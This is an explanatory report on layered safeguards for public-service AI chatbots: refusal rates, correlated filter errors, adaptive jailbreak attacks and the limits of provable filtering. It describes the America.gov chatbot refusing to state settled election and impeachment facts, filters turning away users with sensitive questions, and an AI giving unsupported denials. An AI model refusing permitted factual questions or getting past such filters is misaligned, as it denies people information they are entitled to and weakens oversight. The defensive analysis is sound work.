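Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, found that a single search can help models abstain correctly. They asked 27 models 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*, using a wiki as it stood in March 2025. Of these questions, 300 concerned features that the wiki described only later. Some models ran both with and without extended reasoning, making 40 configurations. A single search raised correct abstention in 38 of them. Allowing up to two more searches lowered it again in 30, while average accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

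The two studies' results probably differ because they used different kinds of unanswerable questions. A model can identify a question about tiger eggs as flawed without looking anything up, so search only adds distracting text. For an ordinary question about a recent change, retrieving passages that lack the answer can help the model detect a gap it would otherwise miss. Questions to a government service are often of the second kind, which favours searching once and then stopping.

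Thakur and colleagues also counted unsupported denials, which a simple "answered or refused" measure can miss. When asked about copper horse armor, which was added to the game after the wiki's cut-off, Qwen3 32B replied that it was not a recognised item and gave no protection. The lack of information about the item was not evidence for either claim. If a minister announced a new childcare grant and the index did not yet contain it, the equivalent reply would be "There is no such grant." A parent might believe that and not apply. "I can't find this grant in the guidance I have" would be accurate and would prompt them to check elsewhere.

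### America.gov and the 2020 election

Political refusals are harder to judge because the operator has an interest in the answers. On 29 September 2026, the day America.gov launched, a user asked whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election. The chatbot replied that official federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome, which contradicted President Trump. The next day, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." Both replies appear in The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

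Some refusals had begun even earlier. The chatbot's answers started to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, according to Weissert (2026) in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*. The chatbot also declined to say whether he had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

The change was uneven. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the morning of 30 September the chatbot refused to answer questions about the election, the attack on the Capitol and Barack Obama's birthplace. A colleague in Arkansas asked who had won in 2020 and got an answer. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers again too.

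Nobody has established the cause, although the headline of Weissert's article blames the White House. A former government technology official told Lotz that factual but politically charged questions may be so close to a model's threshold for "too political" that its response varies by chance. The service also uses two models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, which may treat such questions differently, and it can reuse stored answers for up to two hours. Another expert accepted that chance could explain the pattern but said the guardrails might also favour what the president or his party wants. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

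The chatbot's behaviour on other subjects does not settle the matter. On 30 September it still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever. This counts against an attempt to protect Trump from all contradiction, but it would be consistent with a narrower change aimed at elections.

There is a good case for keeping a government chatbot politically neutral. Whoever holds office controls it and could easily turn it into a campaign tool. Even if no one intends that, a chatbot that discusses politics freely will produce some answers that praise or criticise a party, and those answers will look official. People of every political view also need to trust the service when they ask about their pensions or taxes. Limiting the service to practical matters avoids much of this risk.

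Election results and impeachments are official facts. Federal records show that Biden won 306 electoral votes to Trump's 232 in 2020, and the records of Congress document impeachments. Refusing to state these facts makes settled matters look disputed and denies people information from the source that should be best placed to give it. It also benefits one side if the withheld facts are mostly those that embarrass the current government.

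The better rule is to answer questions about the official record and decline requests for opinions. "Who won the 2020 election?" should get the vote count and a link, while "Did the better candidate win?" should get a polite refusal. A language model will sometimes misclassify a question, so the operator could write fixed answers to the most predictable ones. Publishing the rule would let outsiders check whether the service treats both parties equally. America.gov's instructions are secret, and so are GOV.UK Chat's rules on political rhetoric.

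### Whose questions go unanswered?

An average refusal rate can hide large differences between groups. GDS's 88% figure does not show who asked the other 12% of questions or what those questions were about, and the benchmark results above come from prepared questions, not from a population of users.

False refusals probably affect some people more than others, because filters react to alarming subjects that some people have to mention to get help. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's simple filter, for instance, blocked "What is suicide?" A woman asking whether she can get housing after leaving a violent partner must describe violence, and somebody seeking treatment for addiction will probably name a drug. Unusual wording can also count against a user, as New York's auditors warned.

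A low overall rate of false refusals could hide a much higher rate for sensitive questions. Suppose a service receives 10,000 legitimate questions, of which 100 concern abuse, drugs or self-harm. If it wrongly refuses 10% of those and 1% of the rest, it makes 10 + 99 = 109 false refusals. The overall rate is only about 1.1%, but people with the most sensitive questions are ten times as likely to be turned away. Adding more filters could widen the gap if they all react to the same words.

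A standard refusal is also more harmful to these users than to most. They may have needed courage to ask, may not try again, and may be unable to phone a general helpline while someone else is in the house. When a filter blocks a question about suicide or domestic abuse, the service should at least show the number of a specialist helpline and, where one exists, a way to get in touch by text. Staff can write that message in advance, so its content does not depend on the model.

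## Do several layers together fail less often than one?

Every filter and checker described so far misses some of what it should catch, so operators use several in the hope that one will catch what another misses. In a simple calculation, this looks very effective. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful questions, and a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other, then the second layer misses a tenth of the 10% that got past the first. Only 1% of harmful questions get past both.

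*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends the calculation to ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail in one case in ten billion. If the layers always fail together, all ten fail in 10% of cases, and nine of them add nothing. The paper is about methods of making AI models safe, but the arithmetic applies to any set of protections.

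### How correlation changes the result

Real layers usually fall between these extremes. For two layers that read the same text, the exact probability that both miss is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the misses. The part before the plus sign is the result for independent errors, and the rest corrects it. When the layers miss equally often, ρ has a simple meaning. It is the second layer's miss rate on texts that the first layer missed, minus its miss rate on texts that the first layer caught.

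If each layer has a miss rate of 10%, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.4 raises it to 4.6%. At a correlation of 0.4, the second layer misses 46% of the texts that the first missed, but 6% of those the first caught.

Layers that have nothing in common can still have correlated errors, because some texts are hard for any filter. Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmful questions are plain and 100 are obscure, and each layer misses 5% of the plain ones and 55% of the obscure ones. Each layer then misses 100 questions, or 10%. If the errors are independent within each group, both layers miss about 2 plain questions and 30 obscure ones, so about 32 get through, compared with 10 if the errors were independent across all 1,000 questions.

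The formula needs miss rates measured on the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that a working stack runs its layers in sequence, and an early layer may change what a later one reads. Miss rates from separate tests may in that case give the wrong answer.

### A second judge or a set of rules?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often layers miss the same things. The layers protected AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools and can do damage such as deleting a database. The test set contained 1,119 written actions, including 560 that the layers should have blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, much as GOV.UK Chat looks for email addresses. The other four were LLM judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet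 and Opus.

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, they would have had about 6 misses in common (1.1% of the actions). They had 29 in common (5.2%), and the formula gives a correlation of about 0.43.

The rule layer was less accurate than either judge and missed 75 dangerous actions (13.4%). If its misses were independent of Opus's, the two would have shared about 8 (1.4%), and they shared 7 (1.3%). Of the 59 dangerous actions that Opus missed, the rules caught 52 and Haiku caught 30. The rules were much more useful than Haiku as a second layer despite being less accurate, probably because matching characters and judging meaning fail on different texts.

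### Equivalent independent layers

Yang expresses such results as a number of equivalent independent layers. If n layers each have a miss rate of g and their errors are independent, together they miss gⁿ. The calculation runs this backwards, from the joint miss rate to n:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂).

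- Haiku and Opus: g = 0.105, so n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.32
- The rules and Opus: g = √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119, so n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) ≈ 2.06

Adding Haiku to Opus was therefore worth about a third of an independent layer, while adding the rules was worth a whole one. Opus and the rules scored slightly above 2 because they shared fewer misses than independence predicts, but the difference is a single action.

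The other pairs followed the same pattern. Any two judges were equivalent to between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, while the rules paired with any judge were equivalent to between 1.80 and 2.13. Using judges from different companies did not help much. Yang tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on part of the set, and pairing it with the other judges gave only 1.31 to 1.43 layers.

A stack can have a high number and still miss most harmful texts. Two layers that each miss 90% of harmful texts, with independent errors, count as two full layers but together miss 81%. The rule layer missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in one group of Yang's test cases, which dealt with subjects the rules did not cover, such as cloud services.

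Improving one layer may not improve the stack either. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's misses fell by a fifth. But three judges working together already caught every action that the new rules caught.

The results also depend on whether anyone responds when a layer asks for human review. GPT-5.5 asked for review of 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those requests count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses, and switching between the two counts reversed five of the study's comparisons. GOV.UK Chat cannot yet hand a conversation to staff, so the second count is the relevant one for a service like it. On that count, adding the rules to three judges caught 17 to 28 more dangerous actions, depending on the judges, while adding the fourth judge caught at most 13 more.

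The study tested agent actions rather than chatbot answers, and no adversary adapted to the layers. For both reasons, the results probably overstate how well rules would protect a chatbot. Computer commands have a fairly fixed form, whereas someone who wants help faking payslips can ask in many ways, and an attacker who knows the rules can write something that none of them matches. Yang also helped to develop the rule layer, and his team had revised it using some of the test cases. On 558 risky commands that another team had collected, the errors of the paired rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Even on the main test set, Yang's team detected no correlation between the rules' errors and the judges' but could not establish that they were independent.

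### Nine judges, about two opinions

Adding many judges does not stop them from failing on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

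Kohli calculates the number of effective votes, a different measure from Yang's. For k judges with an average correlation of ρ between their errors, it is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. As the number of judges grows, this figure approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6, so even a hundred similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

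A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar tasks, the majority did worse than the best judge. The correct answers came from the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. A safety stack also works differently from a vote, because one layer is usually enough to block a text, whereas a judge who is right can be outvoted.

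### Testing the whole stack

Yang's layers and Kohli's judges faced fixed sets of texts. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layers against an automated attacker that adapted to them. One layer was a guard model, which is a language model trained as a safety filter. The others included filters for unusual text, probes that read the protected model's internal numbers, and an added instruction encouraging the model to refuse. The researchers distinguish three questions that people often confuse:

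- Can an attacker get the same harmful request past each layer, using a different text for each?
- Do two layers miss the same text?
- How much gets past the complete stack when the attacker targets it as a whole?

Two filters can be vulnerable to the same request without being vulnerable to the same wording. An attacker might get a request about fake payslips past each filter with a different wording, but each filter would still block the wording that fooled the other.

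When the attacker targeted each layer separately, the layers seemed to share many weaknesses, mostly because some requests were easier than others to get answered. Excluding the guard model, the correlations between pairs of layers ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the model with no protection had a similar correlation, 0.62.

The test on shared texts shows another way to misread a correlation. One text filter and one probe had a correlation of 1 across 800 texts, but only because neither blocked any of them. An operator who looked only at the correlation might conclude that the two layers work alike.

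The guard model was much stronger than the other layers, so the researchers also tested a stack of the remaining six. They predicted that 47.3% of requests would get past this stack, because that share had got past all six layers when each was tested separately. This prediction already accounts for layers blocking some of the same requests; multiplying the six separate rates would have given about 14%. When the six layers were tested together, the attacker succeeded on 57.3% of requests. The best of the six alone let through 64.7%, so adding the other five lowered the rate by 7.4 percentage points, less than half the predicted gain. The researchers also tested four pairs of layers, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

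The prediction for false refusals was also too optimistic. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven layers when each was tested alone, but the full stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these 23 refusals to interactions between the layers, two of which change how the model generates its answer instead of just blocking text.

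The protected model was Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and the harmless prompts were written to resemble harmful ones. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about a current public service. The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b, another small model from 2023 that refuses much more readily. The attacker again succeeded against six layers more often than the separate tests predicted, on 6.3% of requests instead of 1.3%. The researchers could not compare false refusals in the same way because the stack refused every harmless prompt.

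Even the guard model's good result depended on the attacker. On Vicuna, it let through 3% of requests from the main attacker and 19% from another that made only a thirtieth as many attempts. A supplier's figure for a filter or a stack is therefore hard to interpret unless the supplier also describes the attacks used in testing.

### Why false refusals accumulate

In most stacks, any layer can refuse a question, so a harmful question gets through only if every layer misses it. Adding layers therefore reduces misses, but each new layer is another chance to refuse a harmless question by mistake.

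Suppose that each layer misses 10% of jailbreak attempts and wrongly refuses 2% of ordinary questions, and that all errors are independent. Three layers together then miss 0.1³ = 0.1% of attempts and refuse 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9% of ordinary questions. The table applies these invented rates to the 508 jailbreak attempts and about 26,000 ordinary questions from the GOV.UK Chat pilots.

| Layers | Attempts missed | Ordinary questions refused |
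|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 520 |
| Two | 5 | 1,030 |
| Three | fewer than 1 | 1,529 |

Adding a second layer stops about 46 more attempts but turns away 510 more people with ordinary questions, or about 11 people for each extra attempt stopped. Adding a third stops fewer than 5 more attempts and turns away another 499 people, or more than 100 for each extra attempt stopped. Whether an extra layer is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attempt can do, as it does when setting a filter's threshold.

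Correlation between the layers' errors increases missed attempts but reduces false refusals. If all three layers made the same errors, they would miss 51 attempts but refuse only 520 ordinary questions, just like one layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed call a layer that differs from the rest "the expensive kind" because it adds more false refusals. In their test, the seven layers would have refused 39% of the harmless prompts if their refusals had overlapped completely and 81% if they had been independent.

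Ideally, the layers miss different attacks but refuse the same harmless questions. The worst case is the reverse, where extra layers stop no new attacks but turn away more people. Overlapping refusals keep the total down, but they repeatedly affect the same people, such as those with sensitive questions.

### Do overlapping layers still help?

Correlated layers can still be worth having. A layer that only blocks text cannot let more harm through, and it helps whenever it catches something that the others miss. Adding it reduces the miss rate by

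p₁ × (share of the first layer's misses that the new layer catches)

Haiku caught 30 of the 59 dangerous actions that Opus missed, so adding it roughly halved the miss rate, from 10.5% to 5.2%. If the two models' misses had been independent, the rate would have fallen to 1.1%. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling data for online shops, also found a benefit from overlapping judges. Its 21 judge set-ups were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than any single judge.

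This is a good reply to the claim that correlation makes layering pointless, but it leaves out false refusals. An operator who can accept more of them could make the existing filter stricter, which might stop just as much harm without adding another filter.

Karne (2026) compared these options in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, using seven filters, some of which read the internal numbers of the protected model, Gemma-4-31B. The test included 344 harmful requests that the model had answered in at least one trial. Each filter's threshold was the score at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts.

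| Set-up | False alarms | Harmful requests let through, of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single filter | 1% | 153 |
| Best pair, each filter at its original threshold | 1.8% | 108 |
| Best single filter, made stricter | 1.8% | 116 |
| Best pair, limited to 1% in total | 1% | 163 |
| All seven filters, limited to 1% in total | 1% | 184 |

The best pair stopped 45 more requests than the best single filter, but making the single filter stricter achieved most of that gain at the pair's rate of false alarms. When the pair's total false alarm rate was limited to 1%, it did slightly worse than the single filter, because the two filters had to share that allowance and each had to flag less than it would alone. With seven filters, the good ones give up part of the allowance to the weak ones. Overlap was a smaller part of the problem. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the filters missed more of the same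 requests than they would if their misses were independent, but mostly not many more.

The filters also overlapped with another layer, the model's own trained refusals. Every filter caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. In one version of the test, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the refused requests and only 4% of the answered ones. A filter's catch rate on a standard benchmark can therefore greatly overstate what it adds to a service, and testers need to check which layer caused a refusal.

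### Which layers to combine

The evidence favours starting with the best single filter and adding a layer that works differently, rather than another language model with a similar prompt. Fixed rules work well as the added layer when the target has a fixed form. GOV.UK Chat already combines rules with a language model to catch personal data. Its output filter may recognise a disguised address that the pattern check misses. The pattern check finds every normally written card number, which no language model is guaranteed to do. Rules would add much less against jailbreaks.

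GOV.UK Chat's jailbreak check and output filter both depend on language models, so their errors may well be correlated. It should help that the check reads the question while the filter reads the answer, since an innocent-looking question can get a plainly unacceptable answer. GDS has not published how often both miss the same exchange, and outsiders cannot work it out.

A single filter that checks the question and answer together sometimes works better than separate input and output filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of the two designs by Anthropic's researchers. Red teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in the separate filters in 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the single filter in 226,000. The single filter's rate was about half as high, although two weaknesses are too few for a precise comparison. The single filter also cost about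 50% more to run.

The effect of layering also depends on how the verdicts are combined. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) distinguishes "screening", in which either of two stages can flag a request, from "confirmation", in which both must flag it. Confirmation reverses the usual effect of layering by reducing false refusals and increasing misses. With the invented rates used above, two layers that both had to flag a request would refuse only 0.04% of ordinary questions but miss 19% of jailbreak attempts.

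Confirmation can still work well if the first stage is very sensitive. Suppose the first stage catches 99% of harmful questions but also flags 10% of harmless ones. Everything it flags goes to a more selective second stage, which catches 95% of harmful questions and flags 1% of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the two stages together catch 94% of harmful questions and refuse 0.1% of harmless ones. If either stage could refuse by itself, the service would refuse almost 11% of harmless questions. In practice, the two stages would probably tend to flag the same harmless questions, so confirmation would refuse between 0.1% and 1% of harmless questions.

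Anthropic uses this arrangement to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In an early version, a classifier that used little compute screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a stronger classifier. Only the stronger classifier could block. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, and the second combines a probe with a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two kinds of detector complemented each other, which supports combining different methods. A public body that rents its model as an online service would usually need the supplier to run such a probe.

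In a trial, the final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier system. That figure includes justified flags, so the rate of false refusals was at most 0.05%. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight test questions, though this doesn't prove that none exists. Better classifiers account for some of the improvement, but the system also screens for only a few dangerous subjects that hardly any ordinary user mentions. A government chatbot also has to handle insults, political opinions and questions about self-harm, which are much closer to what people legitimately ask, so even with the same design it would probably refuse more legitimate questions by mistake.

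## What can a layered design guarantee, and what can only be measured?

Miss rates and false refusal rates measure how a stack performed in tests, but they don't guarantee how it will handle the next question. A few protections are more dependable because ordinary code applies the same rule every time. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask anyone who proposes a safeguard to separate what they have proved from what they have measured and what they only expect.

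Claims about a public chatbot can be enforced, measured or expected. A claim is enforced if the code or design makes a violation impossible, provided the code is correct and always runs. It is measured if somebody has counted how often it holds, and expected if there is reason to believe it but no published test.

### Three rules that code can enforce

An operator can guarantee that every link in an answer comes from an approved list. Software can compare each link in the draft with the list and remove any that aren't on it. Alternatively, the model can name only the passage it used, and code can look up the address, much as the Carolina Guide does. Either method stops invented links from reaching the user, but not real links to outdated or irrelevant pages. GDS credits its prompts and structured format with preventing invented links in GOV.UK Chat, but doesn't describe checking links against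 a list. Its claim is therefore an expectation or a measurement, though a few lines of code to check the links could make it a guarantee.

GOV.UK Chat also rejects any question that contains 16 digits with no letters between them. Some card numbers can still get through, because American Express numbers have 15 digits and a user can split a longer number across two messages. The rule also does not detect names or other personal details that have no fixed pattern.

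The third rule is that the chatbot cannot change anyone's benefit record. According to GDS's transparency record, the tool takes no actions on behalf of users, and its architecture has a search index, a database of conversations, language models and tools for staff, but no connection to a benefits system. A jailbreak that got past every filter would still leave all payments unchanged. This is the most valuable of the three guarantees because it holds whatever the model writes. It doesn't protect a claimant who reads a wrong answer and then ends a claim they should have kept.

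The guarantee also holds only until the design changes, and an operator needs a different one once its chatbot can submit a form. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service was experimenting with AI that could "help get things done on the user's behalf". Oberoi reports that America.gov plans to handle renewals as well as forms and applications from 2027.

### Sorting the claims about GOV.UK Chat

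Official descriptions do not always separate the three classes. In March 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told Parliament in a writtenaanswer that the chatbot's answers are "exclusively drawn from guidance published on the GOV.UK website" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). GDS makes the same claim in its guidance for users. Code enforces only part of this claim, by controlling which pages enter the index. The rest depends on the model following a prompt that tells it to ignore what it learned in training.

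| Claim | Class | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The service rejects questions with 16 digits in a row | Enforced exactly | Code checks each question |
| The chatbot cannot change a benefit record | Enforced exactly | It has no connection to one |
| 90% of answers are accurate | Measured | Experts and automated tools graded answers |
| All 508 jailbreak attempts failed | Measured | GDS counted them in two pilots |
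| The output filter will "very likely" catch personal data | Expected | GDS has published no catch rate |
| Answers draw only on GOV.UK guidance | Exact for the search, expected for the model | Code selects the pages, and a prompt instructs the model |

The wording for users is more careful. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) says the opening screens are meant to warn users honestly of a "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy". It is fair to call the risk unavoidable, but "small" is harder to defend when one answer in ten falls short of the accuracy standard, even though many of those answers are incomplete rather than false.

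### Why no filter can enforce every rule

Links and card numbers are easy cases because code can check them completely. A perfect filter blocks every output that a rule forbids and passes every output that it permits. Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model that can produce any finite text, such a filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable. A rule is decidable if some algorithm can take any text and determine, in finite time, whether the rule forbids it.

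Half of the proof is immediate: if an algorithm can decide the rule, the operator can use that algorithm as the filter. For the other half, suppose that a perfect filter exists. It then provides a way to decide the rule for any text:

1. Run the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until it produces exactly that text. The search always ends, because the model can produce any text.
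2. Give the filter the text and the prompt that led to it. The filter is perfect, so its verdict is correct.

The search could take longer than the age of the universe, but the definition requires only that it end. So if no algorithm can decide a rule, no perfect filter for it exists.

Every filter for an undecidable rule makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it perfect, which is impossible for such a rule. A filter that blocks everything forbidden must therefore also block infinitely many permitted texts.

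A rule can be undecidable even though its meaning is clear. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. The rule "never output a program that deletes a file" is undecidable for the same reason. For any program, one can write a second program that runs the first without letting it touch any files, then deletes a file if the first one stops. The rule forbids the second program exactly when the first one stops, so an algorithm that decided the rule would also solve Turing's problem. Amer and colleagues prove that a rule against every false statement of arithmetic is also undecidable, whereas a rule that bans a fixed list of phrases is decidable.

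### How much the theorem matters for short answers

The theorem matters very little for a public chatbot, because it assumes that the model can produce texts of any length. A chatbot's answers have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them. Amer and colleagues point out that a list of all the forbidden answers would, in principle, be a perfect filter. Nobody could write that list, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^800 sequences of 200 words. The theorem does not rule out a more compact filter, though their paper cites work by Ball and colleagues in which, under cryptographic assumptions, a perfect filter can exist while no efficient one does.

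The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error, since all the mistakes could be on texts that the model almost never produces. Amer and colleagues show that, for any error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden answer and wrongly blocks permitted ones at a lower rate. The filter passes only the permitted answers on a long list of likely answers. A service that released only answers its staff had already approved would work this way, but with a list of realistic length it would refuse a great many questions.

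Vague rules are a bigger obstacle for a public service. "No political rhetoric" does not define a set of forbidden texts until someone settles the borderline cases, and two careful people could disagree about a sentence on childcare policy. Other rules depend on facts outside the text. "You must confirm your details every three months" is true now but would become false if the government changed the scheme.

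An operator therefore cannot use the theorem to excuse a weak filter. Most of the misses measured so far in this field have ordinary causes, such as narrow training data, and better engineering can reduce them. A buyer can still use the theorem to reject a supplier's promise of a filter that is perfect for any rule. Amer and colleagues recommend that requirements about meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate and the pattern of use and kind of attacker it applies to.

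### Checking actions instead of text

Software can enforce a rule without error when the rule concerns actions the software can intercept. For example, a monitor that sees each action before it happens can stop a program whenever the next action would delete a file. It prevents every deletion and never interferes with a program that deletes nothing, even though no algorithm can always tell from a program's code whether it will delete a file. This works only if the operator can list the forbidden actions and the monitor can see and stop every action.

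A chatbot that submits forms would need this kind of guarantee. Suppose a future version is allowed to update a claimant's address but not their bank details. Code outside the model can reject every attempt to change bank details, even if a prompt injection caused it. The same code cannot ensure that a new address is correct, because right and wrong updates are the same kind of action. Amer and colleagues describe a similar limit for messages. If the forbidden action is delivering harmful text, the monitor has to judge the text, which is the original problem.

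### What 508 failed jailbreaks show

A measured result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose that each jailbreak attempt on GOV.UK Chat succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all 508 attempts fail is then (1 − p)^508. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/508) ≈ 0.0059

A true success rate of 0.59%, or about one attempt in 170, would still produce a record with no successes 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper bound. To lower it to 0.1%, GDS would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

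The risk to the service depends on how often people attack it. Amer and colleagues calculate a minimum for the expected loss per use by multiplying the share of uses that come from attackers, their success rate and the loss from each success. In the pilots, about 1.9% of questions were jailbreak attempts. If that share continued and 0.59% of attempts succeeded, about 113 in every million questions would be successful jailbreaks.

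The calculation treats the 508 attempts as independent draws from one fixed population, but they came from two pilots, and the system changed between them. The later pilot, in the app, supplied only 2,670 of the 26,508 questions. The minister confirmed, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, that the system also stopped every attempt in this pilot, but GDS has not published how many there were. If attempts were equally common in both pilots, there were about 51 in the app, and the upper bound for that version alone is about 5.7%, nearly ten times the bound for both pilots combined.

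The attempts may not have been independent either. One person who tries the same trick 20 times with small changes provides much less evidence than 20 people who each try a different one.

Determined attackers break the assumption more seriously because their attempts are not random. They learn from each failure and change the next attempt. Once they find an attack that works nearly every time, they can publish it for thousands of people to copy. The pilots averaged over all attempts, which presumably included many by curious users who typed one well-known trick and gave up.

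Serious weaknesses can also be too rare for 508 attempts to reveal. In the comparison by Anthropic's researchers described earlier, red teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on one set of filters. At that rate, there is about a 99% chance that 508 attempts would reveal none. Those filters had a different job, so their rate can't be used to estimate how many weaknesses GOV.UK Chat has, but a clean record over 508 attempts doesn't rule out weaknesses this rare.

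GDS does not present the result as a guarantee. According to its transparency record, the AI Security Institute and a separate security check both found that the chatbot was resilient overall, but that nobody can guarantee every jailbreak will fail. GDS's engineers also wrote in May 2026 that no application of a language model is "completely foolproof". The 508 failures are compatible with these statements because they describe past attempts, not future ones. In 2024 GDS also reassured the public that a typical user was highly unlikely to see jailbroken output. That is reasonable too, since a filter can make very few errors in everyday use and still fail against someone looking for its weak point.

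### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

With conformal methods, the operator decides how often an error is acceptable, and software uses labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps the average error within that limit.

In *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply this to retrieval. They want to remove irrelevant passages before the model reads them, while keeping a chosen share of the relevant ones. They measure each passage's distance from the question, which in one version is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

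Suppose an operator has 99 passages labelled as relevant to their questions and wants to keep at least 90% of relevant passages. The software sorts the 99 distances from smallest to largest and uses the 90th as the threshold. When a new relevant passage arrives, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible positions in the order. It is within the threshold in 90 of those positions, so the system keeps the passage with at least 90% probability. In general, with n examples and an acceptable error rate of α, the threshold is the distance at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

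The argument holds however poor the embedding model is. A poor model only loosens the threshold, which lets through more irrelevant text. But the argument requires the new passage to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order.

In the experiments, the method met its targets. On one collection, with a target of 90%, it removed 35% of the retrieved text when it used cosine similarity and 58% when it used relevance ratings from GPT-4o. The answer-quality score rose from 0.69 to 0.70 in both cases. A fixed similarity cut-off of 0.50, chosen without labelled examples, also removed 35% of the text but kept only 76% of the relevant passages on average, and the share varied widely between questions.

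This comparison is less clear than it looks, because the conformal version based on cosine similarity also ends up with a single cut-off, and because the 76% is an average over questions while the 90% target counts all relevant passages together. Counting them together also weakens the guarantee, since a service could keep 90% of relevant passages overall and still discard the only useful one about a rarely claimed benefit.

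A language model supplied the relevance labels, and people reviewed a tenth of them, so the 90% guarantee applies to passages that this model considers relevant. The guarantee also covers only passages that the search has already fetched, and a relevant passage can still be out of date.

### Limiting the share of wrong answers

The same approach can set the confidence score that a draft needs for release, so that the error rate among released answers stays below a limit. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that this can require many refusals. If a share μ of all drafts is wrong and the limit is α, the service must refuse at least

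(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions whenever μ is above α. For example, if 10% of drafts are wrong and the limit is 5%, the minimum is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. Out of 1,000 drafts with 100 errors, the service would have to withhold 53 wrong ones, leaving 47 errors among 947 answers. This assumes a perfect score that never withholds a correct answer. Real scores withhold correct answers too, so the actual refusal rate is higher.

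A guarantee also needs enough labelled answers. The simplest of Kotte's three methods adds a safety margin to the observed error:

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of labelled answers, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. GDS reviewed answers to 1,338 questions in the app pilot. With n = 1,338 and δ = 10%, the margin is about 3.3 percentage points, so an observed error rate of 10% would support a limit no lower than 13.3%.

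Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, using open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. At strict limits, the best method could certify only 80 of them, mostly because the models were wrong too often to begin with. A stronger model would do better, but the minimum refusal rate applies to any model.

Some conformal guarantees are weaker than Kotte's. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that its own limit holds on average over the sets of labelled examples an operator might collect. An agency has only one such set, and an unlucky set can produce a threshold that lets through too many errors. Kotte's guarantee holds for all but a share δ of possible sets, which is more useful to an agency relying on a single threshold.

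### When the questions or documents change

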